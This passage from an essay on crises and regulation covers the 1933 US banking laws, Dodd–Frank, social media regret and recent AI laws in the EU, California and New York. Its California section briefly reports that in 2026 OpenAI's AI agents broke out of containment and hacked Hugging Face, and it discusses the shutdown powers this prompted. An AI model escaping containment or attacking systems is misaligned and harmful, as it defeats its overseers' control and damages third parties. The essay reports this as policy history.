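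1. The failure discredited existing policy. Thousands of banks had closed since 1930, and by early March 1933 most states had shut or restricted those that remained.
2. Attention rose. A Senate inquiry into Wall Street, which had begun in 1932, became front-page news.
3. Bankers lost standing. In February 1933 the inquiry's lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, got Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, to admit that he had avoided income tax by selling shares to his wife at a loss. Mitchell resigned within days.
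4. Prepared proposals passed. Members of Congress had introduced about 150 deposit insurance bills since 1886, and Senator Carter Glass had spent several years on a plan to separate commercial from investment banking.

In Krehbiel's model, a crisis can end gridlock by convincing legislators that existing rules are much weaker than they had believed.

Many disasters change very little. Birkland found that earthquakes produced more sustained debate in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had proposals ready, while hurricanes had no comparable group of experts. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, met most of his conditions. Members of Congress questioned Facebook's founder for two days but passed no general privacy law. A list of laws that followed crises leaves out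 cases like this one, so it overstates how often crises lead to laws.

### American financial laws after 1929 and 2008

The table counts time from the stock market crash of October 1929 and from the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

| Law | Time to signature | Votes | What Congress later weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act of 1933 (companies selling shares must disclose their finances) | 3 years 7 months | Voice votes in both chambers | Narrowed investors' right to sue in 1934 |
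| Banking Act of 1933 (deposit insurance, separation of commercial and investment banking) | 3 years 7 months | House 262–19, Senate voice vote | Ended most of the separation in 1999 |
| Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (created the Securities and Exchange Commission) | 4 years 7 months | House 281–84, Senate 62–13 | Eased some duties for smaller companies in 2012 |
| Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 (stricter bank supervision, new consumer agency) | 1 year 10 months | House 237–192, Senate 60–39 | Freed many mid-sized banks from automatic strict supervision in 2018 |

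Voice votes leave no record by party. Democrats held 313 of the 435 House seats after the 1932 election and could have passed the early laws there alone, but few Republicans put up much resistance. Only 13 senators voted against the Exchange Act, though the Senate had about 35 Republicans. Dodd–Frank came much closer to a party-line vote. Three Republicans in each chamber supported the final bill, while 19 House Democrats and one Democratic senator opposed it. It received 60 votes in the Senate, exactly the number needed to end a filibuster. By 2010, polarization had made such laws much harder to pass, but Congress still passed a major one.

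The crises of 1929 and 2008 were not enough to produce stronger regulation without an election. Most of the delay after 1929 came under President Herbert Hoover. After Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, the first two laws passed in less than four months. Dodd–Frank also followed an election that gave one party the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In a two-party system, most of the votes a governing party loses after a financial crisis go to a single opposition party, which may then have the majority it needs to pass new rules.

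Distrust of government did not prevent Dodd–Frank either. In a spring 2010 Pew survey, 22% of Americans trusted Washington to do what is right most of the time, but 61% favoured stricter regulation of large financial companies. This fits Aghion and colleagues' model.

Five years after Dodd–Frank passed, agencies had finished a little under two-thirds of the nearly 400 rules it required, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In 2018, with the support of 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus, Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also the lighter standards and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 law. In July 2025, Congress cut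 the maximum budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau almost in half.

Legal scholars disagree about whether legislating during a crisis is wise. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that the act included proposals advocates already had ready, even though research gave little reason to think they would prevent fraud. On this view, having proposals ready is a danger as well as an advantage. John Coffee replied in 2012 that investors are too scattered to defeat the financial industry in normal times, so reformers have to act while the public is angry and correct mistakes afterwards. He described a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and loosens as memories fade. Dodd–Frank's history fits this curve better than that of the early laws, since deposit insurance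 and the Securities and Exchange Commission still exist long after memories of the 1929 crash faded.

### Social media as a warning

Many American politicians present AI as a second chance to regulate a new technology. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, "We failed on social media (and still are)." Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also called the handling of social media companies a mistake when he discussed AI rules for children (Smith, 2026, *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*). Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, told Tech Brew (2025) that he did not want to be adding AI policies 10 to 20 years late. State legislators from both parties faulted Congress in a 2025 letter for failing to act on social media's harm to young people and asked it not to stop them from acting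 on AI (*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*).

The comparison also shaped the argument over the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Maria Cantwell called one version "Section 230 on steroids", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

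These statements show that politicians expect the comparison to persuade people. They are weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind, since a legislator who wanted AI rules for other reasons would use it too. Regret about social media was also unlikely to produce an AI law by itself, since it did not get even a widely supported social media bill through Congress. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Wake Up To Politics attributes such failures to lobbying.

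In New York, the link between social media and AI regulation may have been the legislators who worked on both, more than a general lesson. Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and also campaigned with parents' groups on social media issues. "Congress has failed to act," Gounardes said at one of these events, according to Pluribus News. The New York State Senate quotes Bores praising the state's earlier law to protect children from social media addiction and calling for similar protection for adults. Work on social media gave these legislators practice in writing rules for technology companies, and perhaps allies for the next bill.

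The lesson seems to have been applied most easily to protecting children. In September 2026, California enacted 13 laws to protect them from technology, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Companies had also learned from social media. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) describes technology firms helping states draft rules for chatbots while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

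#### Whether Europe acted earlier

Judging by the dates, the European Union (EU) seems to have acted much faster on AI than on social media. It adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, 16 years after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. It published its AI Act less than two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

However, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and only four months after it proposed the DSA. The DSA was not yet law, so officials could not have learned from how it worked. The result also depends on the choice of starting date, because banks and employers were using AI to sort applicants long before ChatGPT, and the 2021 proposal was mainly about such uses.

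Social media may have influenced the AI Act's content more than its timing. The DSA makes the largest platforms assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Council, which represents member governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. This chapter places a similar duty on developers of the most capable models. The Council and Parliament could add it quickly because a bill was already before them, much as Kingdon would expect.

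The European Parliament approved the DSA by 539 votes to 54 and the AI Act by 523 to 46. Populist parties had grown across much of Europe since 2008, but both laws still passed by large majorities. Enforcement has been slower. The Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than three years after the law's adoption.

### AI laws since 2024

Legislators in Europe, California and New York all passed AI laws and all gave up something to do so, or soon afterwards.

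| | Earlier version | Current version | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 | The same rules from December 2027 and August 2028 | Most other rules apply |
| California | SB 1047: ability to shut models down, annual outside audits | SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force |
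| New York RAISE Act | Coverage based on the cost of computing, higher penalties | Coverage based on revenue of $500 million, lower penalties, a new oversight office | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

#### The European postponement

High-risk systems under the AI Act include those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a product. The Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment delaying the rules for these systems on June 29, 2026, ComplexDiscovery reports. The amendment entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. It also added new prohibitions, which took effect on December 2.

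The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow such standards can presume they comply with the law. The Commission requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Some countries were also slow to set up national supervision.

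An earlier loss of public trust does not easily explain this failure of governing capacity. Writing a standard for a fast-changing technology is difficult, and the EU set its deadlines before anyone knew how difficult. Worry about European competitiveness also favoured delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act regulates too much and that the amendment bought time without fixing this. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could also agree that the amendment only bought time.

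#### California after the OpenAI incident

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Eight of the state's members of Congress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The incident exposed a gap in the law less than a year after it took effect. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered his agencies to prepare stronger rules. Two months later, they recommended mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout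 a model's development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

The bill Newsom had vetoed included both outside testing and the ability to shut models down. This sequence closely matches Kingdon's theory, in which a visible failure gives an old proposal a second chance. But these measures are still recommendations. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither of California's two new laws on AI auditing requires developers to undergo an audit, and that one starts only in 2029. The state attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill with "speed limits" for AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

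The hack was a focusing event but not a social shock, because few people lost work, savings or reliable information. This matters for the rival account because a government may learn from a frightening incident without the kind of loss that damages trust.

#### New York and other states

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump issued an order against state AI regulation, on the understanding that legislators would make the amendments described in a National Law Review analysis. The final version dates from March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The state's new AI oversight office, which can write and apply rules, made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November it opened registration for large developers, and the state attorney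 general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The office's staffing may matter more than the law's wording, since a regulator with a handful of employees would struggle to check the reports it receives.

Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports all three state laws' focus on transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law that relies on disclosure still has to define what companies must disclose, and the definition in California's SB 53 did not cover the first serious case.

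Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois, so these states show that one party can pass AI laws when it controls every step, not that hostile parties can cooperate. Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were pressing on with AI bills while Congress stalled, but that the bills were narrower than before. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, argued in February that states should be free to act where Congress has not, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies SB 53 to affect AI governance in other countries too. If so, deadlock in Congress does less harm than it seems to, unless federal law or the courts override the states.

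### The case for sceptical citizens

Some political theorists deny that high trust should be the goal. Pippa Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) compares people's trust with the trustworthiness of their institutions. Norris warns against both *credulous trust* in institutions that do not deserve it and *cynical mistrust* of institutions that do. Sceptics avoid both mistakes by checking whether an institution deserves their trust. Using surveys from many countries, Norris found that trust follows the quality of government more closely in open societies, where people have education and a free press, than in closed ones, where many people trust governments that serve them badly.

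The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon argues in *Counter-Democracy* (2008) that distrust has always had a function in democracies between elections. Citizens watch officials, block decisions and bring wrongdoers to judgment, through the press, protest groups and courts. With AI, journalists could read companies' safety reports, employees could report concealed incidents, and families could sue over a chatbot's advice.

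The usual reply is that scepticism helps only if people can tell good institutions from bad ones. Suppose two countries each have one honest regulator and one corrupt one. In the first, 80% of people trust the honest regulator and 20% trust the corrupt one. In the second, 50% trust each. Average trust is 50% in both countries, but only in the first do people trust the honest regulator more. Most trust surveys report only the average, but the useful measure is the gap between trust in good institutions and trust in bad ones, which is 60 points in the first country and zero in the second.

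Norris accepts much of this reply, since her argument depends on open information. Rosanvallon warns that constant suspicion can turn into populism. The evidence on whether people can make the distinction is mixed. Mobile internet helped people judge corruption more accurately. In the United States, however, trust in federal agencies' information depends heavily on which party holds the presidency, and supporters of the two parties cannot both be judging the same agencies well.

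AI makes it harder for a distrustful public to tell whether its demands for action have been met, because few voters can assess a safety test and the federal testing centre has not been publishing its evaluations of the most advanced models. Laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act could help by giving journalists and researchers information they can check.

### When shocks build capacity

The cases suggest several conditions under which a shock strengthens regulation. Each is a hypothesis drawn from a few cases, and at least one case fits it poorly.

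| A shock may build capacity when | Case in favour | Case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| People blame an industry's conduct, not a minority | Pecora's hearings in 1933, compared with antisemitic propaganda about Danatbank in Germany | Anger at banks after 2008 helped to pass Dodd–Frank, yet far-right parties in Europe also gained |
| Advocates have proposals ready | Deposit insurance in 1933 | Federal privacy bills failed after Cambridge Analytica |
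| An election gives reformers a majority | The US elections of 1932 and 2008 | The EU passed its AI Act without any such change |
| Government limits people's losses | New Deal relief, compared with British austerity | US areas exposed to Chinese imports drew more benefits and still moved away from the centre |
| A new agency has secure funding and defenders | Federal deposit insurance | Congress cut the consumer agency's protected budget in 2025 |

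The United States met all five conditions in 1933, so we cannot tell from that case which of them mattered. A crisis can also strengthen a country's bank regulator while leaving its legislature unable to work effectively. The 2008 crisis, for example, led to stricter bank rules in many countries but lowered trust in European parliaments.

A fairer test would start with the shocks instead of the laws. Researchers could list every banking crisis or industrial accident above a certain size, record which conditions were present before looking at what followed, and then measure new rules, agency staffing and trust ten years later. The interval matters because Dodd–Frank would have looked like a clear success in 2012, before Congress freed Silicon Valley Bank and others of its size from the strictest supervision.
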